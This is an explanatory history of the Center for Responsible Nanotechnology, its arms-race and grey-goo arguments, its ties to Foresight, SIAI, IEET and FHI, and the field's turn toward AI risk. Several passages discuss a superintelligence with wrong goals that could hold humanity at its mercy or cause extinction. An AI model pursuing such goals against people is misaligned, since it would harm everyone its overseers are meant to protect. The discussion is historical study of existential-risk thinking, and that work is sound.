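# The Center for Responsible Nanotechnology and the First Existential-Risk Organizations

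## What was the Center for Responsible Nanotechnology, and what did it warn about?

The Center for Responsible Nanotechnology (CRN) was a small, volunteer-based think tank in the United States. It studied the benefits and dangers of molecular manufacturing, the proposed use of programmable nanoscale machines to build products with atomic precision. Chris Phoenix and Mike Treder founded CRN in December 2002. They mainly feared that the technology would start an arms race much less stable than the nuclear one.

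Several other organizations had overlapping concerns. Eric Drexler and Christine Peterson founded the Foresight Institute, a nonprofit, in 1986 to prepare society for nanotechnology. The Singularity Institute for Artificial Intelligence (SIAI), founded in July 2000 and later renamed the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, worked on superintelligence, an intelligence far more capable than any human in nearly every field. The Institute for Ethics and Emerging Technologies (IEET), founded in 2004, promoted transhumanism, the view that people should use technology to overcome biological limits such as ageing. Nick Bostrom's Future of Humanity Institute (FHI), at Oxford University from 2005 to 2024, studied existential risks, the risks of human extinction or of the permanent destruction of humanity's potential.

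### Molecular manufacturing

The idea goes back to the 1986 book *Engines of Creation*, in which Drexler, an American engineer, imagined tiny mobile "assemblers" that would bond atoms together, a few at a time, in almost any stable pattern. His later designs look more like a conventional factory on a very small scale. Open Philanthropy's *Risks from Atomically Precise Manufacturing* (2015), a grantmaker's brief investigation of the field, describes a desktop machine that takes in simple molecules made of common elements such as carbon and oxygen. Arrays of nanoscale devices, with their own motors and gearboxes, grip the molecules and guide them into place, where they react. A data file sets the order of the steps, as in a 3D printer. This proposed machine is called a nanofactory, and it could build other nanofactories. The terms "molecular nanotechnology" and "atomically precise manufacturing"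 mean roughly the same as molecular manufacturing. Nobody has built a nanofactory, and scientists have long disagreed about whether anyone can.

Most of what is called nanotechnology is quite different from molecular manufacturing. Phoenix and Treder explained the distinction in *Nanotechnology as global catastrophic risk*, their chapter in the Oxford volume *Global Catastrophic Risks* (edited by Bostrom and Cirkovic, 2008). Ordinary nanoscale technologies use large machines to make tiny, simple things. A chemical plant can produce nanoparticles that block ultraviolet light, but someone has to mix them into the sunscreen. Such processes can seldom carry detailed instructions down to the nanometre, so their products are mostly repetitive or partly random. Some of the particles may be toxic, and Phoenix and Treder wanted toxicologists to test them, but they considered this a familiar kind of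 industrial hazard, not a global catastrophe. In molecular manufacturing, the machines would be nanoscale, and together they would make finished products of any size.

### How CRN began and ended

Phoenix, a former software engineer, lived in Arizona. Treder, who had worked in business and for nonprofits, lived in New York. They got to know each other by email, and around spring 2002 Phoenix sent Treder some research on how quickly molecular manufacturing might develop. Treder's reply had the subject line "Holy hell!" Semiconductor Digest's *Voices from the grass roots call for responsible nano policy* (2003) profiled the pair that May, when CRN was five months old and its founders had still never met in person.

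CRN stayed tiny, and Howard (2005), in *Blogging responsibly*, introduced it to readers of a nanotechnology blog as two men whose impact far outweighed their numbers. They published a monthly newsletter and, from January 2004, a daily weblog. In August 2005 they convened the CRN Task Force to study the social implications of molecular manufacturing. CRN was an affiliate of World Care, an international charity, and in late 2007 its home page described it as "completely dependent on small grants and individual contributions". One grant came from NASA's Institute for Advanced Concepts, for research that, according to the Foresight Institute's *Moving closer to real molecular manufacturing*, contributed to a study of how to reach molecular manufacturing from existing tools.

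CRN seems to have wound down from late 2008. In February of that year Treder was still writing about plans for the next five years, but the IEET's James Hughes then persuaded Treder to become that institute's full-time managing director. Treder had held the post for three years by the time Hughes wrote *Big Changes Afoot for the IEET in 2012* (2011). Phoenix went on using the title of CRN's director of research until at least August 2014, though little of the organization remained by then. Open Philanthropy's table of organizations in the field lists CRN's revenue and assets for 2013 as "not available", and a later profile of the problem, *Risks from atomically precise manufacturing*, reports that the researcher Ben Snodin was unaware of any recent relevant work from CRN.

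### The self-copying factory

CRN's central argument starts from doubling. If a nanofactory could build a copy of itself in one day, and every copy did the same, the number of factories would double daily. One factory would become 2^30, or about 1.07 billion, after 30 days. Phoenix was still using this example in an interview with the charity evaluator GiveWell, which published the notes as *A conversation with Chris Phoenix on August 20, 2014* (2014).

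The calculation holds only while feedstock and energy last, and energy would run short first. Phoenix and Treder's chapter gives a preliminary estimate of 200 kilowatt-hours for each kilogram of product. They thought this was comparable to refining aluminium, but a smelter uses only about 15. If each factory weighs one kilogram, the last day's doubling alone adds about 537 million factories and takes about 107 terawatt-hours, roughly twice what all the world's power stations generated on an average day in 2008. The grid therefore couldn't supply enough power to finish the month. Phoenix and Treder answered that nanofactories could also build solar collectors and feedstock plants. Doubling the whole package might then take a few days, though they admitted that this was speculation without detailed designs. At three days per doubling, reaching a billion factories would take 90 days instead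 of 30, which is still very fast compared with any ordinary arms industry.

The argument rested on speed of design as much as on volume of production. In a general-purpose factory, the first prototype would cost no more than any later copy, and nobody would have to retool or retrain. An engineer could hold a new device within hours of finishing the blueprint, throw it away if it failed, and send the file for a successful one to every factory at once. Weapons would improve as quickly as anything else. But Phoenix and Treder pointed out that it is much easier to paste a motor into a computer drawing than to control that motor in a real robot, so software might limit how quickly "smart" weapons improved. They also knew of no detailed published study of what such weapons could do. As a minimum, they suggested that one briefcase of small robots could plausibly kill a large share of the unprotected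 people in a stadium.

### From a lead to a war

If two states are rivals, the one whose factories start doubling first soon has far more weapons than the other, and newer ones. Phoenix and Treder thought a lead of even a few months could be decisive. Both governments can foresee this, so both have reason to race. The leader also has reason to attack before its rival catches up. Phoenix told GiveWell that the leading state might wreck the other's technological base or impose intrusive surveillance on it.

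If every government expects the first state to get nanofactories to strike the others, then a state that acquires them and has not been attacked can conclude that it is the first. That certainty will not last, so the state is under pressure to act immediately.

Phoenix and Treder argued that deterrence would not hold as it did in the Cold War. The nuclear standoff had only two main players, and nuclear programmes are slow, expensive and fairly easy to track. Nanofactories would be cheap, and a "starter" unit, easier to smuggle than a stick of gum, could build bigger ones. Many countries could compete, and the balance between them would keep shifting. Trade would restrain them less, because a country that makes everything it needs has less to lose by fighting its suppliers. Treder had already raised this worry in *War, Interdependence, and Nanotechnology* (2005), an essay on the IEET's website,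 using the example of China, which then relied on more than $40 billion a year of foreign direct investment. Robot soldiers would also spare the aggressor's own troops, and quick rebuilding would make conquered territory worth more even if the war had ruined it.

The case for striking first depends largely on whether one side can gain a clear lead. Mark Gubrud, who wrote on nanotechnology and security, had argued in 1997 that development would be too even for that. Phoenix and Treder replied only that this was unclear. Even if Gubrud was right, a race among equals could still end in accidental war, with autonomous weapons from several sides mixed together and reacting faster than people can. The danger also depends on whether defence can keep up with attack. The 2008 chapter leaves this open, but in 2014 Phoenix thought attack would be much easier. Phoenix and Treder also recognised that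 if their argument is wrong but governments believe it, those governments may launch needless pre-emptive attacks.

### The other risks, and why grey goo came low

War is one of six dangers in the chapter, which deals with global catastrophic risks: risks of death and destruction on a global scale, whether or not humanity would survive. The others are:

- Economic and social disruption. Automated production could remove most jobs in manufacturing, mining and transport faster than people could find new ones. It could also equip criminals.
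- Destructive global governance. The winner of an arms race, or an international body set up to prevent one, might rule the world oppressively and for good.
- Radically enhanced intelligences. These could be people with augmented brains who keep their competitive drives, or artificial intelligences running on nano-built computers.
- Environmental degradation. Billions of nanofactories would give off waste heat, and huge engineering projects could upset the climate.
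- Ecophagy, or grey goo, a hypothetical accident or attack in which self-copying machines consume the environment.

Phoenix and Treder ranked war and oppressive government well above the other risks, and thought at least one of the two was very likely before 2100. They also saw that preventing one could lead to the other, since an authority strong enough to disarm every state could also dominate them all.

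Grey goo was the danger the public had heard of. Freitas and Merkle's *Kinematic Self-Replicating Machines* (2004) reprints Drexler's 1986 warning that tough artificial "bacteria" might spread like pollen and reduce the biosphere to dust in days. The Kurzweil Library's *Molecular Manufacturing* (2003) summarizes a 2003 article in which Phoenix still listed grey goo as a danger, alongside an unstable arms race, terrorism and a black market in nanofactories.

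CRN ranked grey goo below war mainly for engineering reasons. Drexler's original fear of an accident assumed the older idea of free-moving assemblers, whereas a nanofactory would sit on a desk and depend on someone to supply it with prepared chemicals, power and instructions. An arms race would need only working nanofactories and governments that distrust each other. Grey goo would have to move about, find raw materials, turn them into feedstock and energy, and carry a computer with its complete blueprint, all in a body too small to clean up easily. Nobody would build that by mistake, and there would be little reason to build it deliberately, because it has no obvious commercial use and weapons that do not copy themselves would serve most military purposes better.

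CRN still considered grey goo a possible danger. The chapter names irresponsible hobbyists, apocalyptic sects and blackmailers as people who might make it anyway, and Phoenix told GiveWell that someone would probably try eventually. Machines made of something that living things cannot digest, such as diamond, could persist without being very efficient.

### What CRN wanted done

Some campaigners wanted a moratorium on nanotechnology, but CRN's founders thought a ban could not work and would only leave development to less careful people. In the interview *Revolution in a Box*, they placed themselves between "resignation" (giving up on managing the technology) and "relinquishment" (giving up the technology itself). They wanted molecular manufacturing developed as fast as it safely could be. In 2003 they asked for a government-funded feasibility study, and then for a single international development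 programme.

They also wanted worldwide restrictions on how people used nanofactories. The machines would be widely available, so that poor countries could share in the benefits, but with built-in technical limits. One version in the 2008 chapter gives the public a simpler machine that assembles products from ready-made blocks about a micron across. The designers would leave dangerous functions out of the blocks. For defence, Phoenix and Treder suggested a fully transparent research organization that would give its work away to everyone.

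Built-in limits have to hold everywhere because, by Phoenix and Treder's account, a single unrestricted nanofactory could make more nanofactories and any weapon in its repertoire, even for an unskilled user. Someone would therefore have to police the whole world, which brings back the danger of a global authority that nobody can remove. They conceded that the new institutions they had in mind faced serious practical problems.

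In *CRN at Five Years Old*, Treder (2008) acknowledged that some of CRN's positions had failed to win people over. The restricted personal nanofactory almost always got a good response. Worldwide restrictions were among CRN's most controversial proposals, but Treder saw no reason yet to change them. CRN's rejection of laissez-faire was also controversial, and Treder allowed that CRN might be wrong and that looser, networked solutions might work better than rules from above. Treder considered the demand that governments settle policy before the technology was complete "arguably unachievable", but worth repeating because it made people notice how disruptive molecular manufacturing could be.

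Phoenix later moved much further in that direction. In the 2014 interview, Phoenix said that a government could develop the technology in secret, on the model of the Manhattan Project, perhaps in as little as ten years and without warning. Or hobbyists and academics could develop it gradually in the open, as volunteers had done with RepRap, a 3D printer designed to print its own plastic parts. Phoenix now considered the open route safer, which GiveWell's notes record as a reversal. This view still followed CRN's old reasoning about leads, since open and gradual work is not centered on the military, gives society time to adjust, and makes it less likely that one country gets far enough ahead to frighten the others. But it also gives the tools to hobbyists, some of whom the 2008 chapter had listed among the possible makers of grey goo. Phoenix did not treat the matter as settled, and suggested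 that a funder first pay a group of experts to check whether the secret route would really lead to war, and whether the technology was too dangerous to develop openly.

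## Which people and events connected CRN to the other organizations?

CRN was connected to the other organizations mostly through people who belonged to more than one of them. A tie could be a full-time job, a name on an advisory board, or a talk at the same conference, and these are very different kinds of evidence for how closely two organizations were connected.

### The Task Force and its essays

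In August 2005 CRN announced four charter members of its Task Force: Nick Bostrom, the inventor and futurist Ray Kurzweil, the science-fiction author David Brin, and Jerome Glenn, who ran the Millennium Project, a futures-research programme. CRN's press release, which survives as ScienceBlog's *Kurzweil, Others Form Task Force on Nano's Societal Implications*, introduces Bostrom as director of FHI. IEET's *Treder Forms Task Force to Study Societal Implications of Nanotech* (2005) identifies Bostrom as the chair of IEET and Treder as an IEET Fellow. Bostrom's membership therefore gave CRN a formal tie to both FHI and IEET, which were very new.

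Treder attributed the timing to an announcement by the Foresight Institute, an older organization. Foresight and Battelle, a research organization, had just announced a technology roadmap for "productive nanosystems", and Treder wanted policy discussion to keep pace with the engineering.

CRN promised that the Task Force would develop comprehensive policy recommendations. The Task Force's members first wrote 22 essays for the journal *Nanotechnology Perceptions*, eleven of them on 27 March 2006 and the rest that May. The nanotechnology researcher Robert Freitas asked whether molecular manufacturing was too dangerous to allow, Tom Cowper wrote about policing, and Phoenix argued for limits. The Foresight Institute told its readers that they would know most of the March authors from its conferences. Attendance alone is limited evidence, but it suggests that CRN was drawing on people Foresight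 had already brought together.

In one of the March essays, *Is AI Near a Takeoff Point?* (2006), the nanotechnology researcher J. Storrs Hall looked at how much computing power a machine would need to match a human. Kurzweil's figure was 10,000 trillion operations a second. Other estimates, including one by the roboticist Hans Moravec, were between 10 and 100 trillion, which the fastest supercomputer of 2006 already exceeded. Hall argued that the figures were consistent, because Moravec assumed that programmers would imitate the mind's functions at a higher level, with purpose-built algorithms.

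Michael Vassar, who later led SIAI, wrote "Corporate Cornucopia" about how companies would develop molecular manufacturing. According to the summary on the Lifeboat Foundation's *Advisory Board* page, "Corporate Cornucopia" describes the technology as the largest commercial opportunity ever, but argues that investors would struggle to keep the profits because it would be easy to copy, militarily important and disruptive to existing institutions. Vassar concluded that companies would develop it much more slowly than the size of the opportunity suggests. This conclusion is in tension with CRN's sense of urgency, although it does not lessen the danger of a race between governments.

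Bostrom's *Nanoethics and Technological Revolutions* (2006) discussed nanotechnology in light of earlier upheavals, starting with farming and the printing press. When people took up farming, their population grew rapidly even though their diet and living conditions were worse at first. Denser populations later sped up cultural and technological change. FHI lists the essay among its own publications and links to a copy on IEET's website, so the same piece appears in the records of three organizations. These records refer to a single co-publication and should be counted as one link.

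### Careers across the organizations

CRN's earliest formal tie was to Foresight. In June 2003, *CRN Forms Board of Advisors* (Treder, 2003) listed six advisers, including Eric Drexler, who was then Foresight's chairman, and Glenn. Drexler's seat is evidence of some goodwill towards CRN, but it doesn't show how often CRN asked for his advice or whether he learned anything from CRN.

The firmest link is Treder's own move to a job at IEET. Treder was still CRN's executive director on 14 November 2008. According to IEET's *Opening Remarks* (2010), Treder held that post for six years, which puts the move at around the end of 2008. Treder then joined CRN's board of advisors, so a weaker connection continued.

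Jamais Cascio, a foresight consultant and writer, was director of impacts analysis at CRN while also a senior fellow at IEET, according to Institute for the Future's *Future Now*. Cascio's dates at CRN are less certain. *Jamais Cascio*, an entry on the careers website The Org, gives 2006 to 2009 and a different title, "global futures strategist". IEET was calling Cascio a Fellow by November 2008, and its *Cascio Receives Special Recognition* (2009) uses the title Senior Fellow.

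Vassar is the main link to SIAI, now called MIRI. In MIRI's *Introducing Myself* (16 February 2009), Vassar told supporters that he had been taking over the management "over the last few weeks". Edge's *Michael Vassar*, a short biography, says his presidency ended in January 2012. In MIRI's *January 2013 Newsletter* (2013), his successor Luke Muehlhauser wrote that Vassar had resigned more than a year before. Vassar therefore led SIAI from early 2009 until around the start of 2012, and took over nearly three years after the Task Force essays came out.

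By his own account, Vassar had supported SIAI since its founding, more than two years before CRN existed, so the Task Force doesn't explain his involvement with SIAI. In the summer of 2007 he raised a $200,000 challenge grant for it. In his newsletter, Muehlhauser thanks Vassar for building up the Singularity Summit, SIAI's annual conference, for nearly doubling the budget between 2009 and 2011, and for starting local communities in New York and the Bay Area, from which SIAI later hired staff. The newsletter does not mention nanotechnology or CRN.

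The Foresight Institute announced Hall as its president within days of Vassar's introduction at SIAI, in *Nanotechnology Public Interest Group Appoints Dr. J. Storrs Hall President* (11 February 2009). In about three months, three people who had written Task Force essays had taken over the running of IEET, SIAI and Foresight. CRN was one of several places where these people kept meeting, so it did not necessarily train them as leaders. Hall, like Vassar, had other routes into the field, including a fellowship at the Institute for Molecular Manufacturing and a job as founding chief scientist of Nanorex, a nanotechnology company. Phoenix sat on Nanorex's scientific advisory board, according to the speaker biographies for the Future of Humanity Institute's *Global Catastrophic Risks Conference*.

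### Oxford and Mountain View, 2008

That conference took place at Oxford's Saïd Business School from 17 to 20 July 2008. It opened on Thursday evening with a keynote lecture by Sir Crispin Tickell, a former British diplomat, followed by a reception to launch the book *Global Catastrophic Risks*. On Friday afternoon James Hughes of IEET gave a talk called "Avoiding Millennialist Cognitive Biases", about the habits of thought that lead people to expect an imminent apocalypse or paradise. Saturday's speakers covered topics including asteroids, pandemics and nuclear war.

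CRN spoke on Sunday morning, under the heading "Unintended Consequences". Eliezer Yudkowsky, SIAI's founder and best-known researcher, gave a 50-minute talk at 10.25 on AI as "The Wild Card". Treder and Phoenix followed at 11.35 with "Small Machines, Big Choices", a 45-minute talk on the looming impacts of molecular manufacturing. Yudkowsky had also spoken on Friday about how to think rationally about the end of the world.

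People from CRN and SIAI wrote for the same book and spoke at the same conference, but the running order is not evidence of a partnership between the two organizations. Hughes (2008), in *Some Pics from the Catastrophic Risk Conference at Oxford*, described the meeting as a way to bring together some of the book's authors. Yudkowsky, Hughes, Treder and Phoenix had all written for the book.

Bostrom and his co-editor, Milan Cirkovic, could have asked many other people to write about nanotechnology, but they chose CRN's founders, which makes the book a slightly stronger connection between CRN and FHI. The editors evidently considered CRN's work good enough to appear alongside chapters on nuclear war and pandemics. However, Bostrom had been on CRN's Task Force since 2005, so he may have invited them partly because he knew them.

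CRN had a larger part in the follow-up, which this time it hosted with IEET and the Lifeboat Foundation, a nonprofit concerned with existential risks. The one-day seminar, "Building a Resilient Civilization", took place in Mountain View, California, on 14 November 2008. IEET's *Reports from Global Catastrophic Risks conference in Mountain View CA* (2008) lists speakers including Anders Sandberg from Oxford, Yudkowsky from SIAI, Hughes from IEET, and Treder, Cascio and Hall. In the newsletter before the event, IEET (2008) told members that many of its people would spend the two days after the seminar at a larger gathering, Convergence 08, with Foresight and the World Transhumanist Association.

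The seminar is the best evidence that CRN took an active part in this network late in its history, because organizing an event together takes more cooperation than attending one. Treder left for IEET within weeks of the seminar.

### Was CRN early enough to be a precursor?

The founding dates rule out some of the larger claims for CRN. Foresight was 16 years older than CRN, and SIAI was more than two years older. Bostrom's first paper on existential risks also appeared in 2002, some months before CRN was founded. Only IEET (2004) and FHI (2005) came later. CRN might have influenced the founding of those two, but it could have affected SIAI only after SIAI had begun its work.

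SIAI's roots in the nanotechnology world were in Foresight, not CRN. At a Foresight gathering in May 2000, Brian Atkins and Sabine Stoeckel talked with Yudkowsky about starting an organization for AI safety, and SIAI was founded two months later. After 2004, SIAI took on Bostrom and Foresight's co-founder Christine Peterson as advisers.

Many of the personal ties are older than CRN too. Transhumanists had been discussing AI and nanotechnology on the extropians' mailing list since 1991. Bostrom joined the list in 1995, and Yudkowsky was a frequent contributor as a teenager. Treder used the list in 2003 to announce CRN's advisers, and signed the message as a director of the World Transhumanist Association, which Bostrom had co-founded in 1998. Hughes came to transhumanism in 2001, partly through Treder.

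The Task Force's membership list doesn't show whether CRN influenced the other organizations. When a small circle sets up several nonprofits, the same names will appear on their boards whether or not any one group changes what the others think. We would need more specific evidence, such as a founder crediting CRN with an idea or an organization changing its programme because of CRN's work.

Histories of the field contain little about the people and events that connected CRN to the other organizations. *Future of Humanity Institute 2005-2024* (Sandberg, 2024) gives most of the credit for FHI's creation to James Martin, who provided the initial money through a new interdisciplinary school at Oxford. It also credits the university's Uehiro Centre for Practical Ethics, which shared its offices with FHI. In its first few years, FHI worked largely on the ethics of human enhancement.

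Sandberg describes the 2008 conference as "an important milestone" in building an academic community, and mentions Yudkowsky as one of the speakers but not Treder or Phoenix. Sandberg must have known of them, having spoken at CRN's own seminar that November. But Sandberg was writing in 2024, when AI had long been one of FHI's main subjects, so Yudkowsky was the natural speaker to mention.

Beard and Torres (2024), in *Ripples on the Great Sea of Life*, date existential-risk studies as a unified field from Bostrom's 2002 paper. They single out the philosopher John Leslie and the astronomer Martin Rees among its forerunners. Nanofactories are one of their examples of a technology that could bring both abundance and danger, and they name Drexler as the most notable of the older "concerned scientists" who joined the new field. They mistakenly put the founding of SIAI in 2005, which would make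 CRN the older organization, but CRN was founded more than two years after SIAI.

These omissions are weak evidence against CRN's influence, since short histories leave out most small groups. The clearest acknowledgement of any influence comes from Hughes, who wrote when Treder, one of CRN's founders, stepped down as IEET's managing director in 2011 that Treder's "passionate engagement has shaped us". Treder had been involved in founding IEET while still running CRN, and as managing director recruited dozens of new contributors and edited their work. Hughes was thanking Treder for those years at IEET, and mentioned CRN only to say that Treder had directed it for several years beforehand.

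## How did concern about catastrophe move from nanotechnology to AI?

People who worried about molecular manufacturing were often also thinking about AI years before CRN existed. They expected each technology to speed up the other. Computers with nanoscale parts might be powerful enough to run a crude AI, and a superintelligence could design nanomachines much faster than people could. CRN's founders listed AI running on nano-built computers among six dangers, and their Task Force published Hall's essay on how close AI was to taking off.

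At first, some of these people hoped that AI would rescue humanity from nanotechnology. Eliezer Yudkowsky, later a founder of SIAI, ranked superintelligence above nanotechnology as a teenager. In *Nanotechnology: Just the beginning*, Yudkowsky (1996) told a stranger who had praised nanotechnology in *Fortune* magazine that intelligence enhancement was "far more powerful". In 1999, he argued that AI had to come first to prevent a war.

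### Yudkowsky's race against nanotechnology

In *Major Technologies*, posted to the extropians' mailing list on 5 January 1999, Yudkowsky (1999) wrote that the most likely killers were grey goo and a nuclear war provoked by the threat of nanotechnology. He expected researchers at Foresight or at Zyvex, a nanotechnology company, to release their knowledge naively, after which someone would destroy the Earth. He saw the best hope as a "seed AI", a program that starts out less intelligent than a person but can redesign itself, then use its added intelligence to do so again.

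Another member of the list, Billy Brown, objected that Foresight had thought carefully about grey goo and that existing nuclear arsenals were too small to end civilization. Yudkowsky replied the same day in *Re: Major Technologies* (1999). He allowed that defences might stop malfunctioning assemblers, but thought that military assemblers would always get through. He also thought deterrence would fail, for much the same reasons that CRN later gave. He took those reasons from Mark Gubrud's paper "Nanotechnology and International Security", so the arms-race argument was circulating well before CRN's founders met.

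By 27 November, Yudkowsky had stopped worrying about grey goo. He wrote in *Re: NANO: Custom molecules (gulp!)* (Yudkowsky, 1999) that "any half-sane designer" could avoid it. Reading about the two world wars had convinced him that governments would build nanoweapons and then use them.

The fullest version of the argument is in a long document that he revised into 2000. Yudkowsky (1999), in *The Plan to Singularity*, reasoned roughly as follows:

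1. Nanotechnology will probably arrive soon. Drexler had given 2015 as a date in 1995. Yudkowsky first put the even-odds date at 2012, then moved it to 2010 or earlier after reports of breakthroughs and large investments.
2. War will probably follow, and it could kill everyone.
3. The danger ends only when something more intelligent than people can manage it. Life as we know it either destroys itself or invents better minds.
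4. AI is the fastest way to get such a mind. At the current pace it would arrive around 2020, and uploading, which means copying a human mind into a computer, around 2040. Extra money and programmers could also speed up AI much more easily than uploading.
5. Someone should therefore build a seed AI by 2010, and preferably by 2005.

By these dates, nanotechnology would arrive about ten years before AI, and the plan was meant to close that gap. (Ben Garfinkel, who works on AI governance, later counted the nanotechnology forecast against Yudkowsky's record.) Yudkowsky also had fallbacks, including self-sufficient survival stations in space. The one he thought most effective was to design a "brute force" AI in advance, ready to run as soon as nanotechnology supplied computers powerful enough to make up for its stupidity.

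The weakest part of the argument is the assumption that a superintelligence would help. A list member called den Otter attacked this assumption in March 1999 in *Re: Yudkowsky's AI (again)* (den Otter, 1999). He quoted Yudkowsky's estimate that humanity had at most a 30% chance of surviving, and replied that Yudkowsky overrated nanotechnology and underrated superintelligence. He called nanotechnology "fairly dumb tech in the hands of fairly dumb people", but thought a superintelligence would have everyone at its mercy. He therefore wanted to delay superintelligence until he could become superintelligent himself.

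Yudkowsky (1999) answered that a superintelligence might decide to spare people, while grey goo certainly would not. He argued that if everyone held out for their own uploading, they would sabotage one another, and the delay would make a war more likely. So people should build a superintelligent AI as fast as possible, "almost regardless" of how likely it was to be hostile. This is a fairly good argument against den Otter's remedy, but not against his point about which technology is more dangerous, unless a nanotechnological war really is close and very likely.

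### How much did this fear explain SIAI?

In July 2000, the month SIAI was founded, Yudkowsky (2000) described a much gentler arrival for nanotechnology in *Re: No nanotech before AI*. Teams of engineers might have to assemble complicated objects painstakingly, with automation coming later. Materials might start at thousands or millions of dollars a gram, with the price falling tenfold every year or so. At that rate, a material that started at a million dollars a gram would take about nine years to fall to a dollar a kilogram.

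He still feared war. Even automated production of plain diamond, he thought, would give one country better fighter jets, and cheap mass-produced nuclear weapons would soon follow. He also worried that governments might classify nanocomputers as military equipment and keep them from AI researchers, including those at SIAI.

Fear of nanotechnology seems to explain SIAI's hurry better than its purpose. *The Plan to Singularity* proposed a Singularity Institute and took its deadline from nanotechnology, and Yudkowsky wrote that he would be "overjoyed" to have until 2020. But he also wanted superintelligence for its own sake, and believed that someone would eventually build it if intelligent life survived. When SIAI opened, he added a note saying that much of the plan was obsolete. His reason was technical and had nothing to do with war. A better understanding of seed AI suggested that a small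 private team might be enough. We also can't tell from Yudkowsky's posts what persuaded his co-founders, Atkins and Stoeckel, to join him.

### Bostrom's ordering argument

Nick Bostrom gave a more careful version of the argument in *Existential Risks* (2002), the paper that introduced the concept of existential risk. He had presented an earlier draft at a Foresight gathering in Palo Alto in April 2001. He thanked Gubrud, Atkins and Treder, among others, for their comments.

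The paper ranks the ways humanity might suddenly go extinct, roughly by probability. Deliberate misuse of nanotechnology comes first, followed by nuclear war, the shutdown of a computer simulation we may be living in, badly programmed superintelligence, engineered disease, and accidental grey goo. Bostrom offered this order tentatively, as a basis for discussion. Superintelligence also appears in a separate list of futures in which advanced life survives but achieves little of what it could have.

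The paper's most detailed policy example also concerns nanotechnology. In it, one laboratory has built an assembler, others are close behind, and dangerous replicators are much easier to make than defences. Bostrom argued that states should then restrict the technology everywhere, by force if persuasion failed. CRN's founders feared that nanotechnology would lead governments to attack pre-emptively, whereas Bostrom thought such an attack could be a duty in this extreme case.

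Bostrom then asked whether superintelligence or nanotechnology should come first. He favoured superintelligence because it could advise governments and speed up work on defences against nanotechnology, shortening the period in which the world was vulnerable. Early nanotechnology would do little to make superintelligence safer, although it would make uploading easier, and uploading might turn out to be the better route to superintelligence. People would have to face the dangers of superintelligence "at some point no matter what", so he thought it better to face them early and get the benefits.

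The unstated assumption is that the superintelligence is safe. A superintelligence with the wrong goals would not protect anyone from nanoweapons, and Bostrom had just ranked such a machine fourth among the possible causes of extinction.

The argument can hold even if superintelligence carries some risk. Suppose nanotechnology has a 30% chance of killing everyone if it comes first, superintelligence has a 10% chance whenever it comes, and a safe superintelligence removes the danger from nanotechnology. If nanotechnology comes first, humanity's chance of survival is 0.7 × 0.9, or 63%. If superintelligence comes first, it is 90%. The 10% risk is the same in both cases, so it doesn't change which order is better.

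But rushing might make superintelligence more dangerous, because people would have less time to learn how to program it. In the example, superintelligence should still come first as long as rushing raises its risk to less than 37%. If nanotechnology poses no danger, though, any increase above 10% only adds risk, and it is better to take more time over AI. The argument for hurrying therefore depends heavily on believing that nanotechnology is both close and deadly.

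### Guidelines borrowed from nanotechnology

By 2001 Yudkowsky was working on the premise under the name "Friendly AI". McCullagh (2001) reported in *Making HAL Your Pal*, an article for *Wired*, that the 21-year-old had spent eight months writing an essay about what happens when computers become far more intelligent than people. Yudkowsky hoped that SIAI's guidelines for AI would match the ones Foresight had written for nanotechnology.

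Foresight was a natural model, since Yudkowsky had signed *Re: Otter vs. Yudkowsky* as a Senior Associate of Foresight in March 2000, before SIAI existed. Foresight Institute carried his announcement that a preliminary version of *Creating Friendly AI* (2001) was open for comment. Drexler endorsed the finished book, praising SIAI for starting to fill "one of the greatest remaining blank spots in the picture of humanity's future".

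SIAI and CRN differed sharply on the role of government. CRN wanted worldwide restrictions and an international programme, while Yudkowsky expected any rules that Congress adopted for AI to be "completely unworkable". Bill Hibbard, a computer scientist at the University of Wisconsin, called this a fundamental error and argued in *Critique of the SIAI Guidelines on Friendly AI* (2003) that making AI safe would require a political process. The idea of guidelines for developers thus carried over from nanotechnology to AI, but SIAI did not adopt CRN's interest in regulation.

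### What people at the Oxford conference expected

Nanotechnology still seemed at least as dangerous as AI to many people in this circle in 2008. At the Oxford conference that July, Sandberg and Bostrom (2008), in *Global Catastrophic Risks Survey*, asked participants for their best guesses about disasters before 2100. The medians for the main technological and military risks were:

| Cause | At least 1 million dead | At least 1 billion dead | Human extinction |
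|---|---|---|---|
| Molecular nanotechnology weapons | 25% | 10% | 5% |
| Superintelligent AI | 10% | 5% | 5% |
| All wars | 98% | 30% | 4% |
| Biggest engineered pandemic | 30% | 10% | 2% |
| All nuclear wars | 30% | 10% | 1% |
| Biggest nanotechnology accident | 5% | 1% | 0.5% |

The respondents thought nanotechnology weapons were much more likely than AI to kill a million people, but equally likely to cause extinction. They seem to have thought that an AI disaster that killed a billion people would very likely kill everyone, since their median estimates for the two outcomes were the same. This reading is tentative, because the two medians may come from different people's answers. Like Phoenix and Treder, they thought nanotechnology weapons were much more dangerous than nanotechnology accidents.

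The survey was informal, and Sandberg and Bostrom warned readers to treat the results with caution. They left out blank answers, although some people may have meant a blank as zero. Respondents may also have given higher estimates for dramatic risks that come easily to mind. People who attend a conference on global catastrophes are likely to take such risks unusually seriously, and the programme included CRN's founders and Yudkowsky. The figures are poor evidence about the risks themselves but better evidence that AI had not yet displaced nanotechnology as a concern among the people most interested in both.

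### The turn to AI after 2008

FHI turned towards AI soon afterwards. According to Sandberg, Bostrom began a book about existential risk in 2009, and its AI chapter grew into a separate book, *Superintelligence* (2014). FHI held its first conference explicitly about AI in January 2011 and hired a technical AI safety researcher the same year.

Meanwhile molecular manufacturing had made little visible progress. In 2015 Open Philanthropy reviewed the subject and found no scientific consensus on whether the technology was possible and no focused effort to build it. In a 2006 report, the US National Academy of Sciences had found no specific flaw in Drexler's calculations but had not accepted them as a reliable guide to what future machines could do. Of the five experts Open Philanthropy interviewed, Drexler and Phoenix thought a dangerous form might be possible within ten years if there were serious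 funding and agreement on how to proceed, while the other three thought it was further away. Open Philanthropy concluded that the technology did not yet pose a significant risk, and that someone watching the field closely would probably see danger coming unless a government worked in secret.

The review also said that research institutes had published technical agendas for making AI safer, but that Drexler knew of no equivalent for molecular manufacturing. Like CRN, he thought the danger lay mostly in what people would deliberately make, which left safety engineers little to study beyond built-in limits on nanofactories. The fear about AI was that a system might do terrible harm without anyone intending it, and researchers could start work on that problem before the dangerous system existed. This probably made AI an easier field for a funder to build. Open Philanthropy kept some interest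 in nanotechnology, and *Dr. Adam Marblestone, MIT Synthetic Neurobiology Group and MIT Media Lab* (2016) records a conversation with Marblestone and Drexler about molecular 3D printing.

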